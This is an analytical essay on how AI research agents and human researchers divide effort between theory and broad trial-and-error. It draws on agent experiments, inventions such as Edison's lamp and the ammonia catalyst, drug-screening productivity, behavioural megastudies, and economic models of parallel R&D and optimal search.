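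Today's agents often fail to benefit from running experiments in sequence. On one task in Wang and colleagues' study, a single agent's average score rose only from 52.0 after six hours to 52.7 after 12, while two agents working together for six hours scored 5.4 points higher than one. Tan and colleagues found that agents make smaller edits as their record of past attempts grows. When a stalled team of four made 30 more proposals per agent, the best score improved by 1.4% if the agents kept their histories and by 9.2% if they discarded everything except the best solution. The results varied widely over three repeats, but discarding the histories also cost about 40% less.

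### Ways around the limits

The most common reply is that experiments can be small. In Whitfill and Wu's model, if runs a thousandth of full size predict full-size results accurately, the computing needed for one full-size run is enough for a thousand trials. But this is a one-off gain, and the small runs must keep shrinking relative to the large ones as models grow. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the computing used to train models has grown four- to fivefold a year and the total supply of chips about 3.3-fold. If a laboratory's computing for research grew only as fast as the chip supply, it could run 18 to 34% fewer full-size experiments each year. Some ideas also fail at small scale but work at full size, so small runs would wrongly reject them.

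Simulation does a similar job for physical research. An accurate simulator of Trammell's robot factory would let engineers test many changes at once without stopping the line. DeBardeleben points out that such a simulator needs real-world measurements to show where its predictions hold, so better simulation makes the remaining experiments more valuable.

Shared logs help agents coordinate. New copies of an agent can start with the same knowledge and read every earlier result without years of training, so Trammell expects a large one-time jump in how many researchers can work together. Wang and colleagues found some support for this. On the task where long sessions barely helped, a team of ten with a forum averaged 79.0, while the best of ten separate agents scored 69.1. But the decline between 64 and 100 agents suggests that current tools don't let a single team grow much larger. A shared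 record can also make agents converge on the same idea.

Of these remedies, only faster hardware shortens a sequence of full-size runs. If ten runs take a day each and each depends on the one before, the sequence takes ten days no matter how many chips are available, but chips twice as fast would cut it to five.

Some economists expect automation to overcome such limits. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) simulate an economy where growth becomes explosive within six years if AI fully automates software research and 5% of research in other sectors. They find that bottlenecks don't change this if automation advances fast enough. Trammell notes that AI researchers could develop better research taste much faster than people do, which would speed up progress without running more experiments at once.

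## Did trial-and-error invention do as well as theory-guided research?

People ran searches of thousands of trials long before AI, and some led to famous inventions. In the best-documented searches, inventors had already used theory to narrow the options before the trials began, although such searches are usually remembered as contests between theory and persistence.

### Edison's lamp

Thomas Edison, the usual example of an inventor who tried everything, used thousands of trials to turn a working lamp into one that people could sell. In October 1879, his laboratory had a lamp whose filament, the thin strip that glows, was made of carbonised cotton thread and burned for about 13 hours. The search through plant fibres came afterwards and led to bamboo, which lasted more than 1,000 hours. Edison later claimed to have tested no fewer than 6,000 plants as sources of carbon for the filament.

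By 1879 Edison also knew what kind of filament he needed. He wanted to light whole districts from one power station, and the copper wires could have cost more than anything else. A lamp that uses power P and has resistance R draws a current of √(P/R), so wires with resistance r waste Pr/R as heat, which is a fraction r/R of the lamp's power. If the lamp has 100 times the resistance, the wires can have 100 times the resistance for the same fractional loss, and so need only a hundredth of the copper. Rival lamps used thick carbon rods with a resistance of a few ohms. Edison, helped by the physicist Francis Upton, aimed for about 100 ohms, which required a long, very thin filament.

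The calculation didn't determine what to make the filament from. Edison spent much of his first year on platinum and other metals, because carbon burns up in air, and returned to carbon once better pumps gave him a good vacuum.

Nikola Tesla, the electrical engineer, said after Edison's death in 1931 that a little theory and calculation would have saved Edison 90% of his labour, which is equivalent to a tenfold rise in the base rate of success. But Tesla joined Edison's company in 1882, after the main work on the filament, and Edison's team had already done the most valuable calculation. No theory of the time could have predicted which plant would make the best carbon.

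### The ammonia catalyst

Ammonia, the raw material of most fertiliser, forms when nitrogen and hydrogen combine:

N₂ + 3H₂ ⇌ 2NH₃.

The reaction releases heat and turns four volumes of gas into two, so thermodynamics predicts that low temperature and high pressure favour ammonia. But the reaction is far too slow at low temperatures. The German chemist Fritz Haber worked out how much ammonia the gases could yield at different temperatures and pressures. At 500 °C, ammonia makes up about 0.1% of the mixture at ordinary pressure and about 18% at 200 times that pressure. In 1909 he produced a steady flow of ammonia at high pressure with a catalyst of osmium, a metal too scarce for industry.

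The chemical company BASF assigned Alwin Mittasch to find a cheaper ammonia catalyst. His team built small high-pressure reactors in which samples could be changed quickly, and by early 1912 it had run about 6,500 tests on some 2,500 materials. The important lead came early, in late 1909, when a sample of Swedish iron ore did far better than pure iron, which chemists had already tried. The team then looked for the impurities responsible and arrived at iron with small amounts of aluminium oxide and potassium compounds. Ammonia plants still use very similar mixtures.

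A catalyst speeds up a reaction but can't change how much ammonia the gases eventually yield. If Mittasch had tested his 2,500 materials at ordinary pressure, even a perfect catalyst would have produced a mixture with 0.1% ammonia, and all of them would have looked like failures. Haber's theory led him to search under conditions where a catalyst could succeed, but it didn't predict that a trace of potassium would matter, which only trials could show.

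### Radio

Radio began with theory. James Clerk Maxwell's equations predicted electromagnetic waves in the 1860s, and in the late 1880s Heinrich Hertz built an apparatus to produce and detect them. People trying things at random probably would not have found these waves, since nobody would have known to build a detector.

Physicists expected radio waves to travel in straight lines, as light does, so a signal from England should have passed far above a receiver in America. Guglielmo Marconi had no better theory, but his signals had kept travelling farther than expected. In December 1901 he reported hearing a signal from across the Atlantic. Some historians doubt that he did, but in tests on a ship two months later he picked up signals at around 2,000 miles at night. The physicists had the right equations but had left out a layer of the upper atmosphere that reflects radio waves back to the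 ground.

Marconi made a few expensive trials rather than thousands of cheap ones, so his success is weak evidence on whether running many trials works. It does show that rejecting every idea that experts expect to fail can mean rejecting one that would work.

### Drugs: cheaper trials, fewer successes per dollar

These inventions are famous because they worked, and nobody has counted the long searches that found nothing. Drug research gives a fairer test because its industry-wide figures include failures.

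The tools for making and testing compounds improved enormously. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) quotes a review's estimate that new methods raised the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year perhaps 800-fold during the 1980s and 1990s. High-throughput screening, in which machines test large collections of compounds against a protein involved in a disease, became about ten times cheaper after the mid-1990s.

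Yet the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending fell about a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010. Scannell describes this trend in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*. He and his colleagues had named it in 2012 by reversing the "Moore" in Moore's Law. Approvals held at 20 to 30 a year while spending grew. Approvals have roughly doubled since 2010, partly because companies develop more drugs for rare diseases, which have fewer eligible patients.

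This doesn't prove that mass screening was useless. A drug approved in 2010 had to meet higher standards than one approved in 1960. New drugs also have to beat good old ones for the same disease, whose prices often fall to about a tenth when their patents expire. Generics now fill over 90% of American prescriptions, up from about a third in 1994. Companies have therefore moved to diseases where research has mostly failed. Without cheap screening, the fall might have been even steeper.

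### Why a better test can beat ten times as many tests

Scannell and Bosley offer an explanation for how such large gains could have achieved so little. Suppose each compound has a score Y on a laboratory test and a true result R in patients, both normally distributed, with a correlation of ρ, the test's predictive validity. A company takes forward every compound that scores at least y, and a compound succeeds if its true result is at least s. The share of chosen compounds that succeed is

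P(Y ≥ y and R ≥ s) / P(Y ≥ y).

Screening more compounds lets the company raise y and keep only the very best scorers. Suppose that 1% of all compounds would work in patients. The formula then gives these success rates for the compounds a company takes forward:

| Predictive validity (ρ) | Keep the top 1 in 1,000 | Keep the top 1 in 10,000 | Keep the top 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 2.6% | 3.0% |
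| 0.2 | 4.6% | 5.9% | 7.2% |
| 0.4 | 14% | 21% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 34% | 46% |
| 0.8 | 72% | 91% | 98% |

If a company's test has a validity of 0.4 and the company keeps the best compound in every 1,000, about 14% of its choices work. Screening ten times as many compounds raises that rate to 21%, while using a test with a validity of 0.5 instead raises it to 23%. The difference is much greater with a very poor test. Raising validity from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles the success rate, while screening a hundred times as many compounds raises it by less than a third.

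In this model, testing more compounds helps when the test is good. At a validity of 0.8, testing ten times as many raises the success rate from 72% to 91%. Scannell and Bosley therefore advise companies to improve the test before they speed it up.

Several weaker tests are a poor substitute for one good test. In one example, a tenth of compounds pass each test and a tenth would truly succeed. One test with a validity of 0.9 finds a success for every 14 compounds screened. Two tests with a validity of 0.7 need 33 compounds, and three with a validity of 0.6 need 70, because each imperfect test throws out good compounds. A second test can make choices worse if its results agree closely with the first test's but only weakly with results in patients.

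The result depends on the assumptions. When successes are much rarer than 1%, a tenfold increase in throughput can be worth slightly more than a gain of 0.1 in validity. Scannell and Bosley got mostly similar results when they repeated their analysis with other distributions.

They also suggest why validity might have fallen. Good tests lead to good drugs, which leaves researchers with less reason to keep using the tests. Infected animals, for example, were a reliable guide to which antibiotics would help people, so researchers found good antibiotics, and the reward for finding another one shrank. The tests still in use are disproportionately those for diseases such as Alzheimer's, where they have rarely led to a cure. The rise in approvals since 2010 fits this account, since genetic methods have made it easier to build good tests for some cancers and rare diseases. But the account remains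 a hypothesis, because nobody can measure validity well. Doing so would require giving patients a large number of compounds, including the ones that failed in the laboratory.

For this reason, the choice of test depends heavily on judgement. Scannell and Bosley suspect that experienced scientists often sense which tests are trustworthy but give too much weight to speed and cost, which are easier to measure. They advise scientists to trust that sense even if it means screening a tenth as many compounds. In drug research, taste has mattered in choosing tests as well as compounds.

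Cheaper candidates don't solve this problem. Writing before today's AI agents existed, Scannell expected AI to help most with chemistry, which was already getting easier, and to have only a modest effect on the industry in the near term. He argued that tests that are bad at identifying good drugs also produce poor data for training AI. He added that companies have weak incentives to build better tests, because rivals can use the results of a new test without paying for it.

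### Watching effects or aiming at a target

High-throughput screening usually starts from a theory that a particular protein causes a disease, so it isn't purely trial and error. Drug researchers call this target-based discovery. The alternative, phenotypic screening, tests compounds on cells or animals for a useful effect, whatever the cause. It is usually slower but may better reflect what happens in a patient.

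An influential count published in 2011 covered 259 drugs approved in the United States from 1999 to 2008. Of these, 75 were first-in-class, meaning that they worked in a new way, and 50 of those were small molecules. Phenotypic screening had found 28 of the 50 and target-based discovery 17, even though the industry had concentrated on targets. Among drugs that followed an earlier one's mechanism, however, target-based discovery had found 83 and phenotypic screening 30. This makes sense if theory helps most once an earlier drug has shown that the theory is right.

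A 2014 recount challenged the first result. It extended the period to 2013 and attributed 78 of 113 first-in-class drugs to target-based discovery. Part of the change came from the extra years, and part from counting antibodies and other biological drugs as target-based. The recount also used a narrower definition of phenotypic screening. Of 33 drugs found without a target, 25 started from a substance with known effects, such as a plant extract, and only eight came from testing many compounds to see what happened. Most of these discoveries therefore relied on prior knowledge rather than undirected search.

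The recount found a similar mixture among the target-based drugs. Of the 45 small molecules, 18 came from high-throughput screening and 18 from compounds that researchers already knew to act on the target or a related one. Chemists designed only six from the target's properties. Timing also affected the earlier count. The median time from first relevant publication to approval for a first-in-class drug was 22 years, and 29 of the 33 drugs found without a target originated before 1985, when the tools for working on targets were new.

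Sadri (2023), in *Is Target-Based Drug Discovery Efficient?*, reviewed about 32,000 articles and patents going back 150 years and found that target-based tests had discovered only 9.4% of approved small-molecule drugs. However, many of those approved drugs date from before such tests were possible. A more serious problem is that all these counts cover only successful drugs. They leave out how many projects of each kind failed and what the projects cost, so none of them gives a success rate for either method.

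### When random experiments beat theory

Simulation can supply the missing failures, because the researcher knows the truth and can record every attempt. *Against theory-motivated experimentation in science* (Dubova, Moskvichev and Zollman, 2021) simulates a community of scientists who choose experiments, form theories and share what they learn. The hidden truth is a set of overlapping clusters of data in many dimensions. Each scientist is a small neural network that compresses its observations into a few numbers and tries to reconstruct the originals from them. The compressed description serves as its theory, and a good theory also reconstructs data the scientist has never seen.

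Some of the simulated scientists chose experiments to confirm their theory, others to refute it or to settle a disagreement between two theories, and others at random. The random experimenters developed the best theories. The theory-led scientists often had theories that fitted their own data well but misdescribed the world, because they had collected a narrow or unrepresentative sample. In the Santa Fe Institute's *Reassessing the scientific method*, Dubova says this result contradicts the way teachers usually present experiments, as planned attempts to confirm or refute an idea.

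This is some of the strongest support for breadth, and it identifies a real danger: researchers who use a theory to decide which data to collect may miss the data that would overturn it. But the model assumes a bounded set of possible experiments, all of them sensible. The blog post *How much should theories guide learning through experiments?* (2022) illustrates this with research on charts. Its "theory-less" researcher ignores hunches about which charts people read best, but still chooses randomly only among kinds of chart that suit the data.

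The number of possible experiments matters a great deal. Suppose five of 100 possible experiments would reveal an effect that the current theory misses. Sixty random picks, with repeats allowed, have a 95% chance of including at least one of the five, while a scientist who tests only where the theory predicts something may never run any of them. If only five of 10,000 experiments would reveal the effect, the same chance requires about 6,000 random picks, or a reason to rule out most of the 10,000.

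## What happened when many behavioural interventions were tested side by side?

Behavioural scientists have recently run trials of many ways to change people's behaviour, called megastudies, that report every result, including the kind of failures that counts of approved drugs leave out. *A guide to megastudies* (Duckworth and Milkman, 2022) defines a megastudy as a massive field experiment that tests many treatments at once, in one large sample, using the same objectively measured outcome.

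### One population, one outcome, one control group

Suppose one team uses a month of text messages to raise students' gym visits by 10%, and another uses six weeks of small payments to raise office workers' visits by 15%. We can't tell whether payments work better than messages, because the people and the period differ, and perhaps the way of counting visits does too.

In a megastudy, an organiser finds a partner that already records the outcome, such as a gym chain or a pharmacy. The organiser sets the length of the trial and the permitted tools, then invites research teams to submit treatments. As in an A/B test, a computer randomly assigns each participant, either to one of the treatments or to a control group that gets only the usual service. Each treatment is therefore tested on the same kind of people over the same period.

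A megastudy also reports its weak treatments alongside its strong ones, whereas researchers often leave unsuccessful trials unpublished, which makes a field's methods look better than they are. Duckworth and Milkman add that scientists can submit riskier ideas, since the whole study will be worth publishing even if their own idea fails.

### Fifty-three ways to get people to the gym

In 2021, Katherine Milkman, Angela Duckworth and colleagues published a megastudy of 61,293 members of an American gym chain who had signed up for a programme to build an exercise habit. The study tested 53 four-week programmes of messages and small rewards, designed by 30 scientists from 15 universities, against a control group. According to the trade magazine American Spa, the basic package paid 22 cents in Amazon points per visit and raised visits by 9% on its own.

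*Megastudy scepticism* (Collins, 2022) reviews the results. Members of the control group went to the gym 1.48 times a week. Twenty-four of the 53 programmes (45%) significantly increased this, by 0.14 to 0.40 visits, or 9 to 27%. The most effective one added a bonus worth 9 cents for members who returned after missing a planned workout. The team estimated that about 5% of its significant results, or roughly one of the 24, were false positives.

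Only 8% of the programmes, or about four of 53, had a measurable effect after the four weeks, according to Scimex's *Which programs give gym-goers the biggest boost?* If none had a lasting effect, two or three would still pass the usual test of statistical significance by chance, so four is weak evidence of lasting change.

The top programmes were also very close together. Telling members that exercise was popular and becoming more so raised visits by 24%, as Milkman told CBS News, compared with 27% for the best programme, a gap of about 0.055 visits a week. Each programme had roughly 1,000 participants, and Collins calculates that comparing groups of this size can reliably detect a difference of about 0.32 visits. The number of people needed grows with the square of the precision, so detecting the smaller gap would take about 34 times as many people in each of the two programmes, more than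 the whole study had.

The study also couldn't explain much about why a programme worked. Four programmes told members how many Americans exercise:

| Message about other people's exercise | Extra visits a week |
|---|---|
| High and rising | 0.345 |
| Low | 0.193 |
| Low but rising | 0.052 |
| High | −0.030 |

Mentioning a rising trend seems to have helped when the number was high and hurt when it was low. Only the top and bottom programmes differed significantly, so this pattern may be noise.

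### Messages about vaccines

Three later megastudies tested text messages that encourage people to get vaccinated. In one, 19 messages sent before a doctor's appointment raised flu vaccination by an average of 2.1 percentage points, but the researchers couldn't rule out that all 19 worked equally well. Another tested 22 messages in autumn 2020 with nearly 700,000 Walmart pharmacy patients, and every message raised vaccination compared with sending none. The best one told patients that a vaccine was "waiting for you", and later trials confirmed that similar wording works.

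*Megastudy shows that reminders boost vaccination but adding free rides does not* (Milkman, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) then tested eight messages about a COVID booster on 3.66 million patients of the pharmacy chain CVS. All eight used the "waiting for you" wording. In the control group, 5.09% of patients got a booster within 30 days, and the messages raised this by 0.95 to 1.20 percentage points.

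One of the eight also offered a free return trip to the pharmacy with the taxi service Lyft. This version raised vaccination by 0.97 points, compared with 1.00 for the plain reminder. The White House had arranged a similar offer with Uber and Lyft in 2021, but nobody had evaluated it.

### Politics and climate

*Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity* (Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues, 2024) describes the Strengthening Democracy Challenge, an open call that drew 252 submissions from 419 people in 17 countries. With the help of 29 experts, the organisers chose 25 of the submissions and tested them in an online survey of 32,059 Americans.

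Twenty-three of the 25 treatments reduced hostility towards supporters of the other party, by 5.0 points on a 100-point scale on average and 10.5 at most. Only six reduced support for undemocratic practices, and five reduced support for political violence. Different treatments generally did best on each measure. These results come from people's answers after a single online session, and the researchers weren't trying to find treatments with lasting effects.

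*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 treatments on 59,440 people in 63 countries, each of whom received one treatment or none. Experts had suggested the treatments, and earlier research supported them. Here too, the best treatment depended on the outcome. Making climate change feel closer raised belief in it by 2.3%, writing a letter to someone in a future generation raised support for climate policies by 2.6%, and frightening or upsetting material made people 12.1% more willing to share information online.

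None of the 11 interventions got people to do more of a tedious task that paid for real trees, and several made them do less. The interventions that reduced tree planting were also the longest, so people may have run out of time or patience. If the organisers had measured only willingness to share, they would have chosen an intervention that reduced the one outcome that required effort.

Megastudies can also show that popular ideas don't work. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (2025) reports that large environmental agencies promote giving people feedback on their carbon footprints, but that this feedback did not change people's behaviour in its tournament.

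### Did anyone predict the winners?

Forecasts give a direct test of research taste. This table compares them with the results in three of the studies.

| Study | Forecasters | Predicted size of the effects | Correlation between forecasts and results | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gym programmes | Practitioners, public health academics and lay people | About ten times too large | No reliable match | Collins |
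| Walmart messages | Lay people | About right | 0.6 | Collins |
| Walmart messages | Scientists who had designed messages | About 25% too small | None | Collins |
| CVS messages | 199 lay people | 6 to 21 times too large | −0.01 | Milkman and colleagues |
| CVS messages | 163 behavioural scientists with PhDs | 2 to 7 times too large | 0.24 | Milkman and colleagues |

In the CVS test, forecasters expected the free ride to work best, but it ranked seventh of eight. Even the lay people who predicted the Walmart results well failed to identify the most effective message.

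The forecasters' record is less damning than it looks. In the gym study, each forecaster judged only three programmes and never saw the full list, and each programme received between five and 17 forecasts from each kind of forecaster. The measured effects were also noisy. By the rough calculation in the next part, even the forecasts of someone who knew every programme's true effect would have correlated at only about 0.7 with them.

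That explanation doesn't apply to CVS, where the groups were very large. But the experts' correlation of 0.24 is based on only eight messages, so it is compatible with anything from about −0.56 to 0.81. Milkman and colleagues also point out that the forecasts of absolute gains were in line with earlier studies, in which more people got vaccinated without any intervention. The forecasters' main mistake may have been not allowing for the low starting rate.

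Experts have also predicted well. Collins cites work by Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos in which academics overestimated the effects of field trials but practitioners did not. In an online experiment on what motivates people to work at a dull task, DellaVigna and Devin Pope found that the experts' average forecast came close to the results. It was more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts, which suggests that a group that can't test everything should average many people's judgements. However, the experts were no better than non-experts at ranking the treatments.

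James Chu, Jan Voelkel and colleagues collected forecasts for the democracy treatments. Academics and practitioners both did better than the public. Practitioners were better at predicting the best treatments, and academics at spotting those that would fail.

### How much of the winner's lead is real?

Because of the winner's curse, Duckworth and Milkman advise researchers to reduce the top estimate. One method, James–Stein shrinkage, moves every estimate towards the average of all the treatments. If x is a treatment's measured effect and m is the average, the adjusted effect is

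m + B(x − m), where B = 1 − (k − 3)v/S.

Here k is the number of treatments, v is the noise variance of one estimate, and S is the sum of the squared gaps between the estimates and their average. If noise is small compared with the gaps, B is close to 1 and the estimates barely move. If noise could explain nearly all the gaps, B is close to 0 and every estimate ends up near the average.

The eight CVS messages have an average effect of 1.048 percentage points, and S is 0.054. For most of the messages, chance differences between groups of this size have a standard deviation of about 0.036 points, so v is about 0.0013. This leaves out noise in the control group, which shifts all eight estimates equally, and treats the smaller free-ride group as if it were as large as the others. Then

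B = 1 − 5 × 0.0013/0.054 = 0.88.

The best message suggested a specific time and place for the appointment. Its measured effect was 1.204 points, which adjusts to 1.048 + 0.88 × 0.156 = 1.185 points. Milkman and colleagues report 1.18 for the best message and 0.96 for the worst, so the worst was about 80% as effective as the best.

The gym results need a much larger adjustment. If groups of 1,000 can reliably reveal a difference of 0.32 visits, noise gives each group's average a standard deviation of about 0.07 visits. If all 53 programmes were equally good, noise alone would typically produce a gap of about 0.32 visits between the highest and lowest measured effects. The actual gap was 0.43. If the effects follow a bell curve, slightly over half of their measured variance is noise, and B is about 0.46. With an average gain of around 0.16 visits, the winner's 0.40 shrinks to about 0.27, a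 rise of 18% instead of 27%. The best programme probably still beat the average, but a repeat would probably show a rise smaller than 27%.

### Breadth after the experts have chosen

Testing eight messages at CVS brought a modest gain. If a pharmacy sent a million people a message of average quality, about 10,500 more of them would get a booster within 30 days. Sending the best message instead would add about 1,300. Most of the increase came from what all eight messages shared, a reminder with wording that had won an earlier megastudy, so the designers were already using what they had learned from one broad test to design the next.

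Experts had also narrowed the field before these trials began. The Walmart study's organisers invited about 100 behavioural scientists and received more than 30 designs. They chose nine by merging similar ideas, checking feasibility and predicting which would have the most impact. *A Crowdsourced Megastudy of 12 Digital Single-Session Interventions for Depression* (2025) recommends starting with interventions that are popular or already have strong evidence. Success rates such as 22 of 22 at Walmart or 23 of 25 for partisan hostility partly reflect this filtering, as with CodeScientist's hand-picked ideas.

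This filtering also makes experts look worse at forecasting. Once a panel has removed the obviously bad ideas, the rest are similar in quality and hard to rank. Forecasters get no credit for being able to tell a sensible message from a useless one.

The bell-curve model of screening gives a rough estimate of how much the democracy panel's selection helped. If the panel's judgement had a correlation of only 0.24 with true quality, the 25 ideas it chose from 252 would be about 0.4 standard deviations better than the average submission. We can't check this, because the study didn't test the other 227.

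An inexpensive change to the design would measure how much the expert panel's taste adds. Duckworth and Milkman mention that organisers can make their final selection by lottery. Organisers could choose half of the treatments by lottery and half by expert panel, then compare the results of the two halves. Collins proposes a similar contest between behavioural scientists and marketers, and doubts that the scientists would win.

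### What each treatment costs

If a reliable comparison takes n people in each group, 53 separate trials, each with its own control group, need 106n people. A megastudy with equal groups needs 54n, because all 53 programmes share one control group. Making the control group about seven times as large as each treatment group would reduce the total to about 34n while keeping each comparison with the control equally precise. But the treatment groups would then be little more than half as large, which makes it harder to tell the programmes apart.

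A megastudy saves money mostly by sharing the set-up. Milkman told Penn Today that most of the gym programmes would cost about $0.75 per person per month at scale, so a group of 1,000 would cost about $750 for a month. Negotiating with a partner, building the software and analysing the data cost far more. Suppose this work costs $100,000 for a simple trial and $1 million for a megastudy. Testing 53 programmes would then cost about $100,750 per programme in separate trials and just under $20,000 per programme in a megastudy. With fewer than about ten programmes, separate trials would be cheaper.

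Interventions tested in a shared set-up are also exposed to the same failures. At CVS, two planned messages never went out, and the researchers had to drop the 985,145 patients assigned to them. Two other messages missed the first of three launch days.

### What this design can't test

Megastudy organisers can randomly assign people to messages, small payments and social activities, but rarely to laws, carbon taxes or international treaties. Duckworth and Milkman say that megastudies may therefore be unable to test many of the most effective policies. Most megastudies up to 2022 had tracked behaviour for a month or two at most, so they provide little evidence about habits that take a year to form. Every team must also follow the same rules, such as a fixed number of text messages, so an original idea that breaks those rules can't be tested.

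The results may not carry over to other settings either. Collins calls this a Catch-22. If an intervention's effect depends heavily on where and when people test it, comparing separate studies is hopeless and a megastudy is valuable, but the winning intervention may fail elsewhere. The gym members had already chosen to join a programme for building exercise habits, and their rewards were Amazon points. Collins wouldn't rely on the results much beyond similar gyms, and suggests repeating the leading programmes with new members to see whether they rank the same.

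## How should effort be divided among research directions?

A megastudy assigns about the same number of people to each treatment and waits for all the results. A research group that pays for each trial can do better by shifting effort as results arrive, but then it has to choose how many directions to start, which to test first and when to stop. Economists have studied these choices since the Cold War, when the American military had to decide how many rival weapon designs to pay for.

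### Several prototypes at once

In 1961, the economist Richard Nelson argued that paying for rival designs can save money as well as time. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, reviews his example of an air force that wants a new fighter. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months, and flight tests then show whether the design is good or poor. Each design has a 40% chance of being good. A good design needs another $50 million and 20 months, while a poor one needs another $100 million and 50 months.

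| Plan | Expected cost | Expected months | Total if a month's delay costs $1 million | Total if it costs $250,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90.0 million | 58.0 | $148.0 million | $104.5 million |
| Two at once | $88.0 million | 50.8 | $138.8 million | $100.7 million |
| Three at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 | $137.3 million | $102.4 million |
| Up to three, one after another | $80.4 million | 65.7 | $146.1 million | $96.8 million |

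A second prototype raises the chance of at least one good design from 40% to 64%. This reduces expected spending on later development by $12 million, which is more than the prototype costs.

Scherer added the plan in the last row, which Nelson didn't consider. In this plan, the air force builds one prototype at a time until it gets a good design. This is the cheapest and slowest of the four plans, so it is the best choice only if delay does little harm.

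Nelson's *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959) recommended parallel projects when the technical advance is large, nobody knows which design is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system. The atomic bomb project met at least the first two conditions. The United States began with five ways of making the bomb material, each expected to cost about $100 million, and took four of them into production. The apparent ranking of the five methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943, so a committee that backed only its favourite would have chosen differently depending on when it met.

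Scherer also calculated how many rounds of trials a group should plan when each trial costs $1,000 and has a 1% chance of success, and the group learns nothing from failures. A success brings in $25,000 a year. If all the trials have to run in one year, the most profitable number of trials is 108, which gives a 66% chance of success. If they can run over two years, the group should plan up to 174, for an 83% chance. Two rounds are considerably more profitable than one, because a success in the first makes the second unnecessary. A third and fourth round add little profit.

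### How many tests per round?

Loch, Terwiesch and Thomke (2001), in *Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives*, worked out the best number of rounds when exactly one of N candidates is right. Each test costs c and shows whether its candidate is the right one. Each round of tests also delays the project, at a cost of d. If the candidates are equally likely, the best number of rounds is the whole-number part of

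1/2 + √(1/4 + 2cN/d),

up to a maximum of N. Earlier rounds should contain more tests than later ones. The table applies their result to 100 equally likely candidates, with a delay cost of $100 per round.

| Cost of a test | Best plan | Expected cost | All 100 at once | One at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | All 100 at once | $150 | $150 | $5,075 |
| $5 | Rounds of 53, 33 and 14 | $513 | $600 | $5,303 |
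| $100 | 14 rounds, starting with about 14 tests | About $6,000 | $10,100 | $10,100 |
| $10,000 | One at a time | About $510,000 | About $1 million | About $510,000 |

The best round size depends only on the ratio of c to d. Cheap tests favour large rounds. Slow results do too, because the delay makes each extra round more expensive. If AI makes tests both cheaper and faster, the best round size could grow or shrink. Loch and colleagues give drug screening as a case where the fall in cost mattered more, so companies moved from testing five or ten compounds per round to hundreds or thousands. Where speed improves more than cost, running quick tests in sequence can save both time and money.

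In this model, a failed test rules out one candidate but doesn't help identify which of the others is right. If results also help researchers choose what to test next, testing everything at once wastes more effort.

The effect of noisy tests on the best plan is less clear. A 1999 draft of the paper argued that they favour larger rounds, because a group needs more tests to be confident and each test takes time. The published abstract concludes the opposite.

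Splitting a problem into independent parts also makes parallel testing more worthwhile. Loch and colleagues cite the example of a safe with ten dials of 100 settings each. Opening it by trial and error takes about half of 100^10 attempts. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, each can be solved separately, and the safe takes about 500 attempts. Ten people could then work on one dial each.

### Weitzman's rule

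Candidates usually differ in cost, chance of success and payoff. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, found the best order for testing them one at a time. He imagined closed boxes, each with an unknown prize. Opening a box costs money and reveals its prize, and the searcher finally keeps only the best prize found. Each box gets a value z, which is the number that satisfies

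c = E[max(x − z, 0)],

where c is the cost of opening the box, x is its prize and E means the average over possible prizes. In other words, someone who already holds a prize worth z would gain exactly as much from opening the box, on average, as it costs. The searcher should open the box with the highest z first, continue in descending order, and stop when the best prize in hand exceeds the z of every closed box.

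For a box that pays R with probability p and otherwise nothing, the formula becomes z = R − c/p. Suppose that box A pays 100 with probability 0.2, box B pays 60 for certain, and each costs 5 to open. Then

- A has z = 100 − 5/0.2 = 75, and
- B has z = 60 − 5/1 = 55.

The searcher should open A, the long shot, first, although its average prize is only 20. If A contains the 100, the search ends. Otherwise, the searcher opens B. The expected result is −5 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × (60 − 5) = 59. A searcher who opens B first should still open A, because a 20% chance of gaining another 40 is worth 8 and opening A costs 5. The expected result is then −5 − 5 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 60 = 58.

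Opening B first is worse because it never saves the cost of opening A. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023) explains a similar example in the same way. The order makes a difference of only 1 here. In Weitzman's example of two industrial processes, starting with the long shot is worth 56.3, compared with 55.9 for starting with the other process. But the long shot also costs more, takes longer and has a much lower average payoff, so most managers would probably put it second.

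The value z is also what a searcher could expect to earn from an unlimited supply of identical boxes. With boxes like A, the searcher would open five on average to find 100, which costs 25 and leaves 75.

If the cost of opening A falls to 1, its z rises to 95. Lower costs also make it worthwhile to search for longer. Suppose there are many options whose quality follows the same exponential distribution, with a mean of 1. Then z = ln(1/c), and finding an option better than z takes 1/c trials on average. At a cost of 0.1, the searcher holds out for a quality of 2.3, which takes ten trials on average. At a cost of 0.01, the searcher holds out for 4.6, which takes 100. Cutting the cost of a trial tenfold therefore makes it worthwhile to run ten times as many, as in Dahan and Mendelson's model of parallel tests with thin tails.

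The rule can fail if the searcher can't open every box. A research manager with money for only one experiment should choose the safe idea, B, because it earns 55 on average and A earns 15. A manager who can run both should start with the long shot, A. Being able to run more experiments therefore changes which ideas good judgement would choose, as well as reducing the need for judgement.

Weitzman assumed that the boxes are independent and that the searcher opens one at a time. If opening one box gives information about others, that box may be worth opening early even if its own z is low. He doubted that a simple rule exists for that case. This seriously limits how well his rule applies to research, where an experiment on one idea often changes what people think of several others.

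### When one trial isn't enough

Weitzman's searcher learns everything about a box by opening it, whereas each trial in a bandit problem gives only a little information. A research method might work on 30% or 60% of problems, and a few attempts won't show which. In a bandit problem, the searcher also collects the reward from every trial, so testing an unfamiliar option means giving up the reward a familiar one would have given.

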